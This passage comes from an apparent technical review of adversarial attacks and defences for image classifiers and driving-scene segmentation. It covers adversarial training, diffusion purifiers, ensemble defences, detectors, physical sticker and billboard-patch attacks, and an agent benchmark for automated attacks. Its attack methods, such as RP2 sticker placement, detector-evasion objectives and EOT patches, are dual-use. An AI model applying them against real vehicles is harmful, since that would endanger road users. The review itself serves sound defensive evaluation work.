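Twelve of the 22 networks had been trained on batches in which half the images were clean, and none of the twelve kept more than 0.51% pixel accuracy. The DDC-AT and SegPGD networks withstood perturbations below 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for ordinary networks. Slightly larger perturbations, still less than one step of an 8-bit image, broke the DDC-AT and SegPGD networks. Gu and colleagues had reported 17.0% mIoU, but their trained weights were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues retrained the networks with their code. The retrained PSPNet had a class-wise mIoU of only 0.02% on PASCAL VOC.

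The share of clean images in training is the likely cause, because Halmosi and colleagues trained PGD networks with the same settings as Xu and colleagues and changed only that share. They do not explain why clean images have such a drastic effect. Training on attacked images alone gave some robustness, but on Cityscapes it halved the clean mIoU, a loss that would affect a driving system on every ordinary frame.

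### PIR-AT: starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues found a way to train a robust segmentation network with less computation. Engineers normally start a segmentation network from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and most earlier defences did the same. PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training) instead takes the backbone from a classifier already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The new layers that produce the pixel labels start from random weights. PIR-AT then runs ordinary adversarial training on the whole network, using only attacked images, a cross-entropy loss and five PGD steps at 4/255.

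The backbone in the main experiments was ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional classifier that keeps 49.5% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. With the UPerNet segmentation design on PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy under SEA depended on the starting point, the number of attack steps in training and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Starting classifier | Attack steps | Epochs | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
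|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% |

The first row shows that training on attacked images alone does not guarantee robustness. Two attack steps and 50 epochs were too few from an ordinary starting point, although the same amount of training can produce a robust ImageNet classifier. With five steps, an ordinary starting point matched the accuracy of a robust one after six times as many epochs. The main benefit of PIR-AT is therefore that it needs less training. This saving excludes the original adversarial training on ImageNet, but suitable classifiers are free to download.

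Croce and colleagues also applied PIR-AT to a PSPNet with the same ResNet-50 backbone design as the DDC-AT network. This network kept 50.6% accuracy at 8/255, where DDC-AT kept none, so the newer architecture is not the only reason for the improvement. Training with their new attack losses gave no gain over cross-entropy.

PIR-AT shows little sign of gradient masking. On ADE20K at 8/255, a PIR-AT network kept 63.1% accuracy when Croce and colleagues attacked it with perturbations computed on another adversarially trained network. SEA, which uses the PIR-AT network's own gradients, reduced accuracy to 33.3%.

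On PASCAL VOC, PIR-AT lowered clean mIoU by only about two points compared with ordinary training. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, clean mIoU fell further, from 41.1% to 31.7%, and mIoU under attack at 8/255 was only 4.9%. Croce and colleagues did not train a PIR-AT network on Cityscapes, so these results do not establish that the method works for street scenes. Matyasko and colleagues used DDC-AT as the robust Cityscapes network in their comparison, and its accuracy fell to 2.7% under masked cross-entropy at 1/255.

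### Large objects survive and small ones disappear

Croce and colleagues concluded that PIR-AT "should become standard" for training robust segmentation networks. Halmosi and colleagues tested the same trained network and drew a less favourable conclusion, although they confirmed its pixel accuracy almost exactly. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255 they measured:

| Measure | No attack | Worst of ten attacks |
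|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.8% | 71.8% |
| Class-wise mIoU | 72.1% | 32.8% |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.1% | 13.2% |

The two versions of mIoU are nearly equal on clean images, but under attack one is two and a half times the other. They differ in where the averaging happens. For C classes and n images,

class-wise: (1/C) Σ_c [ Σ_n TP_cn / Σ_n (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

image-wise: (1/(nC)) Σ_n Σ_c [ TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

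Suppose one image shows a pedestrian who covers 900 pixels and another shows a more distant one who covers 100. The attacked network labels the first perfectly and misses the second completely, with no false positives. Pooling the pixel counts from both images gives a pedestrian IoU of 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9, while averaging the IoUs of the two images gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Missing the distant pedestrian lowers the pooled score by only 0.1 because that pedestrian covers so few pixels.

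Halmosi and colleagues call this pattern a size bias. They argue that PIR-AT protects large objects at the expense of small ones, and their example images support this. Under attack, small birds vanish from the predicted map while most of a large bird remains. The other networks trained only on attacked images instead had a higher image-wise mIoU than class-wise mIoU. A PSPNet trained with SegPGD, for example, scored 13.3% image-wise and 5.9% class-wise.

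However, the 13.2% figure needs checking. In the paper's supplement, the weakest attack on the PIR-AT network lowered pixel accuracy only from 92.75% to 92.37%, yet image-wise mIoU was 20.02% or lower under all ten attacks. An attack that barely changes pixel accuracy can hardly have made the network miss the objects in most images, so something besides small objects must be lowering the score.

Stray pixels could be part of the explanation. If the average for an image includes every class in either the true map or the predicted one, a few pixels wrongly labelled "cat" add a class with an IoU of 0. In an otherwise almost perfect segmentation of a bird against a background, this lowers the mean from about 1 to about 0.67. The clean and attacked scores may also have been calculated with different rules for absent classes. The published formula gives 0/0 for a class absent from both maps, so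 it does not show which rule was used. The evidence for a size bias is reasonable, but 13.2% is therefore a poor measure of its strength.

Neither mIoU shows how many small pedestrians the network still finds under attack. An evaluator could measure this by grouping the ground-truth objects by size and reporting how many the network still finds in each group.

### Background pixels

Background pixels make up 74% of the PASCAL VOC validation set, but many researchers exclude them from training and scoring. Croce and colleagues argue that a real attacker would modify background pixels too, so a network has to be robust on every pixel. They therefore trained their networks with background as an extra class. On ADE20K, this lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on the other 150 classes only from 80.4% to 80.2%.

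Including the background creates a different problem, because a network can score well by protecting it. Halmosi and colleagues recomputed pixel accuracy on true object pixels only:

| Network on PASCAL VOC | All pixels, clean | All pixels, attacked | Object pixels, clean | Object pixels, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, PGD, all attacked | 79.3% | 39.3% | 40.6% | 8.2% |
| PSPNet, SegPGD, all attacked | 79.1% | 46.2% | 38.5% | 9.1% |
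| UPerNet, PIR-AT | 92.8% | 71.8% | 86.4% | 53.0% |

The two PSPNets are only about five points more accurate on clean images than a network that labels everything as background. Most of their apparent robustness comes from background pixels. PIR-AT's accuracy under attack falls by 19 points when background pixels are excluded, but it still labels just over half of the object pixels correctly.

Excluding the background can make a network look better on mIoU. PIR-AT's class-wise mIoU under attack rises from 32.8% to 43.1% without it. Ignoring true background pixels also ignores every false object the network predicts there, so the IoU of the object classes can only go up. Those false positives matter in driving, where they can make a car brake for pedestrians who do not exist. A robust mIoU on PASCAL VOC is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states how the background was treated.

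### Which attacks a 2026 defence faced

EroSeg-AT, the defence in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, appeared in January 2026, after SEA and the tests by Halmosi and colleagues. It trains on images from a new attack, EroSeg, which at first targets only the pixels that are easiest to flip, those labelled correctly but with confidence below 0.8. This threshold rises to 0.91 after one step and 0.96 after two, so that errors spread from uncertain pixels, often at the edges of objects, into more stable areas. Object pixels get a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.

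This is nearly the reverse of TsallisPGD, which begins with confident pixels. Neither paper compares the two attacks. EroSeg beat PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and the newer RP-PGD in tests of 3 to 50 steps on PASCAL VOC, but the comparison did not include SEA.

The tests of the defence were weaker still. They consisted of a Carlini–Wagner attack and PGD with 10 and 20 steps, all at 8/255. For DeepLabv3 networks trained with seven attack steps, the mIoU results were:

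| Dataset and training | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PGD | 46.7% | 40.7% | 30.6% | 21.9% |
| Cityscapes, EroSeg-AT | 50.9% | 43.3% | 33.1% | 25.4% |
| PASCAL VOC, PGD | 65.8% | 52.6% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| PASCAL VOC, EroSeg-AT | 71.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 26.6% |

Doubling the number of PGD steps cut EroSeg-AT's mIoU by about 8 points on Cityscapes and 13 on PASCAL VOC, so the attack had clearly not converged. The 2019 evaluation advice would have required more steps. The reported attacks also include no loss designed for segmentation and no ensemble.

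EroSeg-AT's training method is another reason for doubt, because it minimises the loss on clean and attacked images together. Halmosi and colleagues tested twelve networks trained on half clean and half attacked images, and all twelve lost essentially all their accuracy. EroSeg-AT's attack and the relative weight of its two losses could make it an exception. But its 25.4% on Cityscapes under 20 steps of PGD is close to the 28.7% that Xu and colleagues reported for DDC-AT under six steps of BIM, and ten stronger attacks later reduced DDC-AT to almost zero.

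## 2022 to 2026: defences that clean or check the input at test time

Adversarial training requires retraining an existing classifier, and it mostly protects against the kind of perturbation used in training. Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and process each image as it arrives. A purifier tries to remove the perturbation before classification, and a detector tries to recognise and reject attacked images. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early purifiers, but new attacks in 2018 removed much of the accuracy claimed for both. Researchers revived purification in 2022 using a much better image generator.

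### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a purifier and called the method DiffPure. It first adds Gaussian noise η to the attacked image x_a:

x_t = √α·x_a + √(1 − α)·η

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The constant α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops adding noise a tenth of the way to pure noise, where α is about 0.90. Relative to the picture, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0–255 colour scale, roughly five times the usual perturbation budget of 8.

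Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. But too much noise also erases the object, and the diffusion model may restore a different one. Measured robust accuracy therefore rises at first as the noise increases, then falls.

DiffPure's reported accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images was 89.0% on clean inputs and 70.6% under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, without extra training data, had 65.2% robust accuracy. DiffPure also did well against attacks it had not been prepared for. Under an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations.

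### Why DiffPure was hard to attack

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss through the entire defence. The usual way of computing it stores the output of every layer of the diffusion model at every denoising step, so 100 steps need about 100 times the memory of one. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor.

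Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second equation to recover the gradient. The method's memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

The other obstacle is that DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, so the attacker has to use EOT, which multiplies the computation. An attack with 200 steps and 20 samples per step runs the whole purifier 4,000 times for each image.

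Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a simpler approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed the gradient directly through a shortened version of the purifier, used it to create adversarial images and tested those images on the full defence. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.8%.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient with a technique called checkpointing:

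1. Run the purifier forwards and save only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Go back to the last step, run it again from the saved image, and compute the gradient through that step alone.
3. Pass the gradient to the step before and repeat until it reaches the attacked image.

This costs extra computation, but the graphics processor never holds more than one step's layers. The main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

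| Year of test | Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.6% |
| 2023 | BPDA | BPDA with EOT | 81.5% |
| 2023 | Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.4% |
| 2023 | Shortened purifier | AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| 2023 | Shortened purifier | PGD with EOT | 46.8% |
| 2026 | Exact | APGD with EOT | 42.8% |

*ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier tests insufficient, and measured robust accuracy between 42% and 49% for versions of DiffPure with different amounts of noise. After four years of testing, DiffPure's robust accuracy is therefore about 28 points below the original claim and close to the 44.0% that PGD training reached in 2017, although DiffPure has slightly better clean accuracy.

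In the original paper, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising stage. Most of this difference probably came from an attack that could not handle random gradients, because later figures for the random version are only a few points above 39.9%. Nie and colleagues thought that the randomness itself made the defence stronger.

### Better pictures, weaker defence

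By 2022, researchers treated BPDA with the identity function as the strongest test for purifiers. This test assumes the purifier hardly changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this assumption roughly holds for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion purifiers, which alter the structure of even clean images.

A purifier called GDMP shows how badly this can mislead a designer. GDMP steers the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input, which is meant to preserve the object. Lee and Kim tested it with two measures of similarity, mean squared error and SSIM, a score based on local structure:

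| Steering | No attack | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust, so a designer would choose SSIM for its clean accuracy, but the results under the stronger attack would lead them to reject it. GDMP steers its output to stay close to the input, which is the attacked image, so the steering probably preserves the perturbation along with the object.

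Purification can also make an already robust classifier less robust. Under Lee and Kim's attack, one adversarially trained classifier scored 69.0% alone, 58.2% with a purifier and 53.0% with a purifier that added more noise. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust.

### How many times to run a random defence

A randomised defence can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose the defence labels a perturbed image correctly in 90% of runs. If the evaluator checks the label after each of 50 attack steps and counts any error as a success, the attack "succeeds" with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, even if the perturbation never improves.

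Du and colleagues therefore save the final perturbed images and test them separately. They purify each one 50 times, average the classifier's outputs and count only the resulting label. *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, reported reducing DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues reran it and checked its images this way, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.6%. Their own attack was more effective under the same check, reducing robust accuracy to 42.8%, compared with 45.7% when each image was purified once.

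Tests of newer purifiers vary in strength. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's approach, with 20 samples per gradient. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but still uses it, with full gradients, to compare its method with adversarial training. *PurSAMERE* (2026) makes its purifier deterministic and gives the attacker the random seed, which removes the need for averaging. However, its white-box attack estimates gradients with BPDA and compensates with up to 200 steps, and extra steps do not help if the estimated gradient points the wrong way.

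Purifiers that need little compute also do worse when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for web agents, reports that JPEG compression kept 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that needs neither adversarial training nor a separate purifier. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and higher figures in combination with adversarial training. The defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", has three parts:

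- It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each before and after scaling it back to full size, and gives the whole stack to one network.
- It attaches a small classifier to several of the network's layers, so that each of these layers gives its own logits.
- It combines the layers' logits with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer.

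CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is its third-highest across the layers. The aim is to keep a single layer from deciding the answer. For example, suppose three layers give "stop" and "speed limit" the logits (4, 2), (3, 2) and (1, 9), and the method uses the second-highest score instead of the third. The average logits are 2.7 and 4.3, so with averaging the third layer alone would change the answer to "speed limit". With CrossMax, the first subtraction gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−8, 0), and the second changes nothing because each class's highest score is already 0. The second-highest scores are 0 for "stop" and −1 for "speed limit", so "stop" wins.

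The evidence for the defence was unusually persuasive. AutoAttack had not broken it, and when an attacker started from a blank image and raised the score for "cat" with no limit on the perturbation, cat-like features appeared. Researchers had seen such recognisable perturbations in truly robust networks, so these features suggested that the gradients were informative.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first plotted the loss around an image on a grid spanned by two directions, one leading to an adversarial image and the other random and at right angles to it. The surface was covered in tall spikes, which would trap gradient-based attacks. Fixing the defence's random choices made the surface much smoother but left a marked local minimum. Averaging over many random runs also smoothed the overall shape but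 left small spikes. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from noise in the loss.

They also applied a test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every test image has an adversarial image nearby, then runs the original attack. A sound attack should find all of them, but this one found only 60%.

Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack from known techniques. They trained the defence with its official code and measured robust accuracy on 100 images from each dataset, averaged over ten runs:

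| Attack, each row adding to the one before | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack (separate test) | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more samples and a Carlini–Wagner loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation lowered accuracy on both datasets more than any other addition to the basic PGD attack. The resulting images still fooled the defence with CrossMax in place, so CrossMax had made adversarial images harder for the attack to find without removing them. This makes sense because CrossMax takes each class's score from only one layer at a time, and a small change to the image can switch which layer that is.

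A second attack, based on APGD, reached similar figures. Keeping the worse result for each image gave 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. With only 100 images, these numbers are uncertain by about three points, which is far too little to make the claim correct. Zhang and colleagues could not test the versions with adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

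The attack also had an error in the first version of the report. It ran several stages in a row and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the allowed size. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and using a separate program to check the perturbation sizes and run the defence on the images.

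### Detecting attacked images

A detector gives each image a suspicion score d(x) and rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold T. The attacker now has to satisfy two conditions at once:

f(x + δ) gives a wrong label, and d(x + δ) ≤ T

If the attacker knows the detector, this is still an ordinary optimisation problem. One version is

minimise g(x + δ) + λ·max( d(x + δ) − T, 0 ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

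Here g is the Carlini–Wagner function, which falls to 0 once the label is wrong, and λ sets the weight of the detector. If the threshold T is 0.5 and λ is 5, a perturbation that fools the classifier but has a suspicion score of 0.9 still has a loss of 5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 2, so the optimiser keeps changing it until the score is below T. The detector protects the system only if every perturbation within the budget that causes an error also triggers an alarm. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors in 2017.

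False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. A detector that wrongly rejects 1% of clean images would raise 18 false alarms a minute on a car camera that delivers 30 images a second. An attacker who only wants to stop the car could also trigger the detector on purpose.

Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, propose a detector for robots that rely on segmentation. They take ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet, retrain only the last layer and reduce its output to two classes, clean and attacked. They acknowledge that attackers who know about a detector can bypass many such defences, but they do not test theirs against an attack of this kind.

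Their attack results cover only FGSM and measure its effect on the segmentation network, whose mIoU falls from 1.00 to 0.10 as the budget rises to 0.10. They do not show how often the detector catches attacked images or rejects clean ones. The detector's validation accuracy over the first ten epochs is always 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, which is what a validation set of three images would give. For the ResNet-18 version, seven of the ten epochs combine an accuracy of 0.7 with an average recall of 0.5. With three images, this would mean that the detector assigned all three to the same class. These results do not show that the detector works, even against FGSM.

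### Trans-defense and the missing attack

Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, report much more complete experiments with a denoiser. They use a wavelet transform, which separates an image's coarse shapes from its fine detail, and find that attacks disturb the fine detail most. Their denoising network combines both kinds of information to rebuild a clean image. They then retrain the classifier on denoised images.

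On CIFAR-10, with a test budget of 0.05 (almost 13/255), they report 84.1% accuracy under FGSM, 83.3% under PGD and 83.9% under both BIM and MI-FGSM, a version of BIM with momentum. The best leaderboard network had reached 74% under AutoAttack at the smaller budget of 8/255. A result so far above the record needs strong evidence, and the paper's own comparisons suggest that the attacks were weak:

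| Defence on CIFAR-10 | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 45.6% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial training | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| Denoiser without retraining | 71.7% | 74.8% |
| Full Trans-defense | 84.1% | 83.3% |

Carlini and Wagner completely broke defensive distillation in 2016, so an attack that leaves it at 41.5% is not a useful test of other defences. In the next two rows, the many-step attack does less damage than the single-step one, which is a standard warning sign of a flawed evaluation.

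Pramanick and colleagues also do not say whether the attacker computed gradients through the denoiser. If the attacker used the classifier alone, the test measures protection against someone who does not know the denoiser exists. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so a white-box attack through it would need neither BPDA nor an unusual amount of memory. A white-box attacker could also move the perturbation into the coarse shapes, where the denoiser is designed for less damage.

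### Automating the attacker

Designers often omit adaptive attacks because each one takes skilled work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do that work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of real defences from 46 papers, and 24 from a self-study course whose designers rewrote known defences to be easy to analyse. The model receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must write a program that produces attacked images. An attack counts as successful if it cuts accuracy to less than half its clean value.

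General coding tools achieved almost nothing, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and then extends that to a many-step attack. With the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences (the paper's counts for the real defences vary between 6 and 9 of 51). With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

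Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on most of the 51 real defences before it could attack them. It got 31 to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable. The one-step attack FGSM worked on 13 of these, and the many-step attack worked on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take attack steps but never worked out why they made no progress.

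The agents also failed against the kinds of defence described above. None reduced the accuracy of "Ensemble everything everywhere" below 83.7%, although Zhang and colleagues reduced it to about 11%. None lowered the accuracy of an early diffusion-style purifier by Yoon and colleagues, which Lee and Kim had cut to 33.5%. Even a perfect agent would not score 100%, because the benchmark includes adversarially trained networks that really keep more than half of their accuracy.

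These results describe models from early 2025 and earlier, so they probably understate what newer models can do. Language-model fees were only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so a designer could afford to run an adaptive attack before publishing, and a reviewer or a carmaker could repeat it. Such a test would have been enough to reject k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy the agent cut from 85% to 2%.

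An agent's failed attack would still be weak evidence that a defence is robust, as the purifier and the ensemble show. Attacks that take little effort also depend on working code. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could reproduce the defences in only 46 after a few hours' work on each paper.

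## 2017 to 2026: signs, patches and driving systems

A digital attack changes the pixel values in an image file. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car usually cannot access those values and can only change the scene in front of the camera, for example by putting stickers on a sign. The change must still work when the camera's image reaches the network.

### What a physical attack has to survive

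*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) sets out the main obstacles to physically attacking road-sign classifiers. The distance and angle change as a car approaches. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide covers about 75 pixels at 10 metres but only 15 at 50 metres, where a 5-centimetre detail shrinks to a single pixel. Light, weather and dirt alter the colours. The attacker cannot change the background, whereas a digital perturbation can. Printers can produce only some colours, and they reproduce those inexactly. A change of a few steps out of 255 in pixel value may also be too faint for the camera to record.

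The camera then adjusts the exposure, reduces noise and often compresses or resizes the picture. Arnab and colleagues found that resizing and JPEG compression remove much of a perturbation's effect unless the attacker plans for them.

Physical attackers therefore accept that their changes will be visible. They confine the changes to one object, allow any printable colour, and optimise over many views at once, usually with expectation over transformation (EOT).

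### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues' method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), solves

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y* ) ]

M is a mask that is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the penalty on the size of the change. T_i distorts the stickers to match view i of the sign, and J is the loss for the wrong label y* that the attacker wants. The average E covers real photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and artificially cropped and brightened copies. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together each sticker colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce. The product is 0 for a printable colour and grows as the colour moves away from the printable ones.

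Eykholt and colleagues chose where to place the stickers by first running the attack over the whole sign with an ℓ1 penalty, which favours changing few pixels. This showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then ran the attack again, limited to those areas by a mask shaped to look like graffiti.

In "Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" (2018), Eykholt and colleagues attacked two road-sign classifiers that they had trained themselves, with full access to the weights. LISA-CNN recognises US signs and had 91% test accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with US stop signs added, had 95.7%. They photographed each altered sign from several fixed positions, then filmed it from a moving car. Black and white stickers made LISA-CNN give the chosen wrong label, a speed limit of 45, in 100% of the laboratory photographs and 84.8% of the video frames.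 Against GTSRB-CNN, stickers succeeded in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

### Whether a moving car would be fooled

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017) disputed what these results meant for cars. Lu and colleagues had previously filmed their own adversarial stop signs outdoors and found little effect. Their main objection was that a car needs more than a classifier. It needs a detector to find each object in the scene, draw a box around it and label it. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as the real ones.

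Lu and colleagues attributed the stickers' success against the classifier to cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cut the sign out of each frame and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying it. A close crop removes most of the variation in distance and slant that the stickers were designed to withstand. A detector's boxes are less accurate, so the pattern's position within the box varies. A detector also uses more information, since each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 × 64 pixels and on the sign's surroundings.

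However, the stickers had been designed for the two classifiers, so this was a transfer test. It showed that these particular signs posed little threat to a car with a standard detector, but not that detectors would resist stickers made for them, and Lu and colleagues made no such claim. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* soon extended the attack to detectors, with posters and stickers that made them ignore or mislabel a stop sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) moved the sticker from the sign to the camera, so the attacker did not have to touch the object.

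### Patches beside the road

A segmentation network labels the whole scene, so an attacker might use an adversarial patch on a billboard to corrupt the labels of the road and people around it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested such patches first in image files, then in a driving simulator, and then on a real street.

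They ignored the pixels covered by the patch and divided the others into those the network still labelled correctly and those it did not. The attack computes a gradient G for each group, scales both to the same length and combines them:

γ·G_correct/‖G_correct‖₂ + (1 − γ)·G_wrong/‖G_wrong‖₂

The weight γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. If 90% are correct, those pixels get a weight of 0.9, and when the attack has reduced the share to 30%, their weight falls to 0.3. On ICNet, a fast network, the EOT attack with this loss converged in about 25 passes through the data, while with cross-entropy it was still improving slowly after 200. Gu and colleagues later used a similar idea in SegPGD, with a fixed schedule instead of the measured share.

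Nesti and colleagues compared patches made with and without EOT. EOT varied the patch's position, size and noise during optimisation, whereas patches made without it always stayed at the centre of the image. They first pasted the patches into Cityscapes images. A patch of 300 × 600 pixels, covering 8.6% of the image, reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 0.01 even with EOT, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.67.

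They then put smaller patches on billboards at three sites in CARLA, a driving simulator, and rendered images from the camera of a car placed at random positions near each billboard. For a third type of patch, called scene-specific, they used the exact positions of the camera and billboard to calculate how the patch would appear in each training image. The table gives the drop in mIoU, in percentage points, compared with a random patch. All the patches were 150 × 300 pixels, and the CARLA figures are averages over the three sites.

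| Network | Cityscapes, no EOT | Cityscapes, EOT | CARLA, no EOT | CARLA, EOT | CARLA, scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 16 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| BiSeNet | 24 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| DDRNet | 18 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The patches without EOT had the largest effect on image files but almost none in the simulator. An evaluator who picked the strongest digital attack would therefore have picked one that had almost no effect on a simulated billboard. EOT patches kept some of their effect, but for ICNet and BiSeNet the performance drop in the simulator was about a quarter or less of the drop on image files. The comparison is inexact because a billboard's size in the image changes with distance and Nesti and colleagues had retrained the networks on CARLA images.

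For the street test, they drove around their city to collect 1,000 images, optimised an EOT patch for ICNet on them and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster. The poster changed the labels in a sizeable area around it, whereas a random poster did not. Labels further away stayed the same, and the effect weakened with distance from the camera. The main paper shows this in example images but gives no mIoU for the printed patch, so it does not quantify how much of the patch's effect was lost in the real world.

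Nesti and colleagues concluded that segmentation networks are fairly robust to real patches, and questioned whether these attacks matter in practice. Their street test is weak evidence for the first conclusion. It used a poster with about one-fourteenth the area of the simulated billboards, which measured 3.75 × 7.5 metres, and they never tried the scene-specific attack outdoors, although it was usually the strongest in CARLA.

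### Transformers and convolutional networks fail differently

Three of the same researchers later tested the effect of damaging only part of an image. In *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025) compared 14 segmentation networks on Cityscapes, measuring accuracy separately inside and outside the damaged area. Two of the networks were SegFormers, which are transformers whose attention layers can combine information from all parts of the image. The rest mainly used convolutional layers, which combine nearby pixels.

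For natural damage, they divided each image into squares of 256 × 256 pixels and corrupted about half of them at random. Accuracy at the highest severity was:

| Network | Undamaged image | Noise, inside | Noise, outside | Snow, inside | Snow, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 42.2% | 77.7% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| DeepLabV3 (ResNet) | 80.6% | 16.3% | 58.1% | 22.3% | 66.1% |
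| PSPNet | 81.6% | 15.6% | 59.8% | 11.6% | 60.4% |

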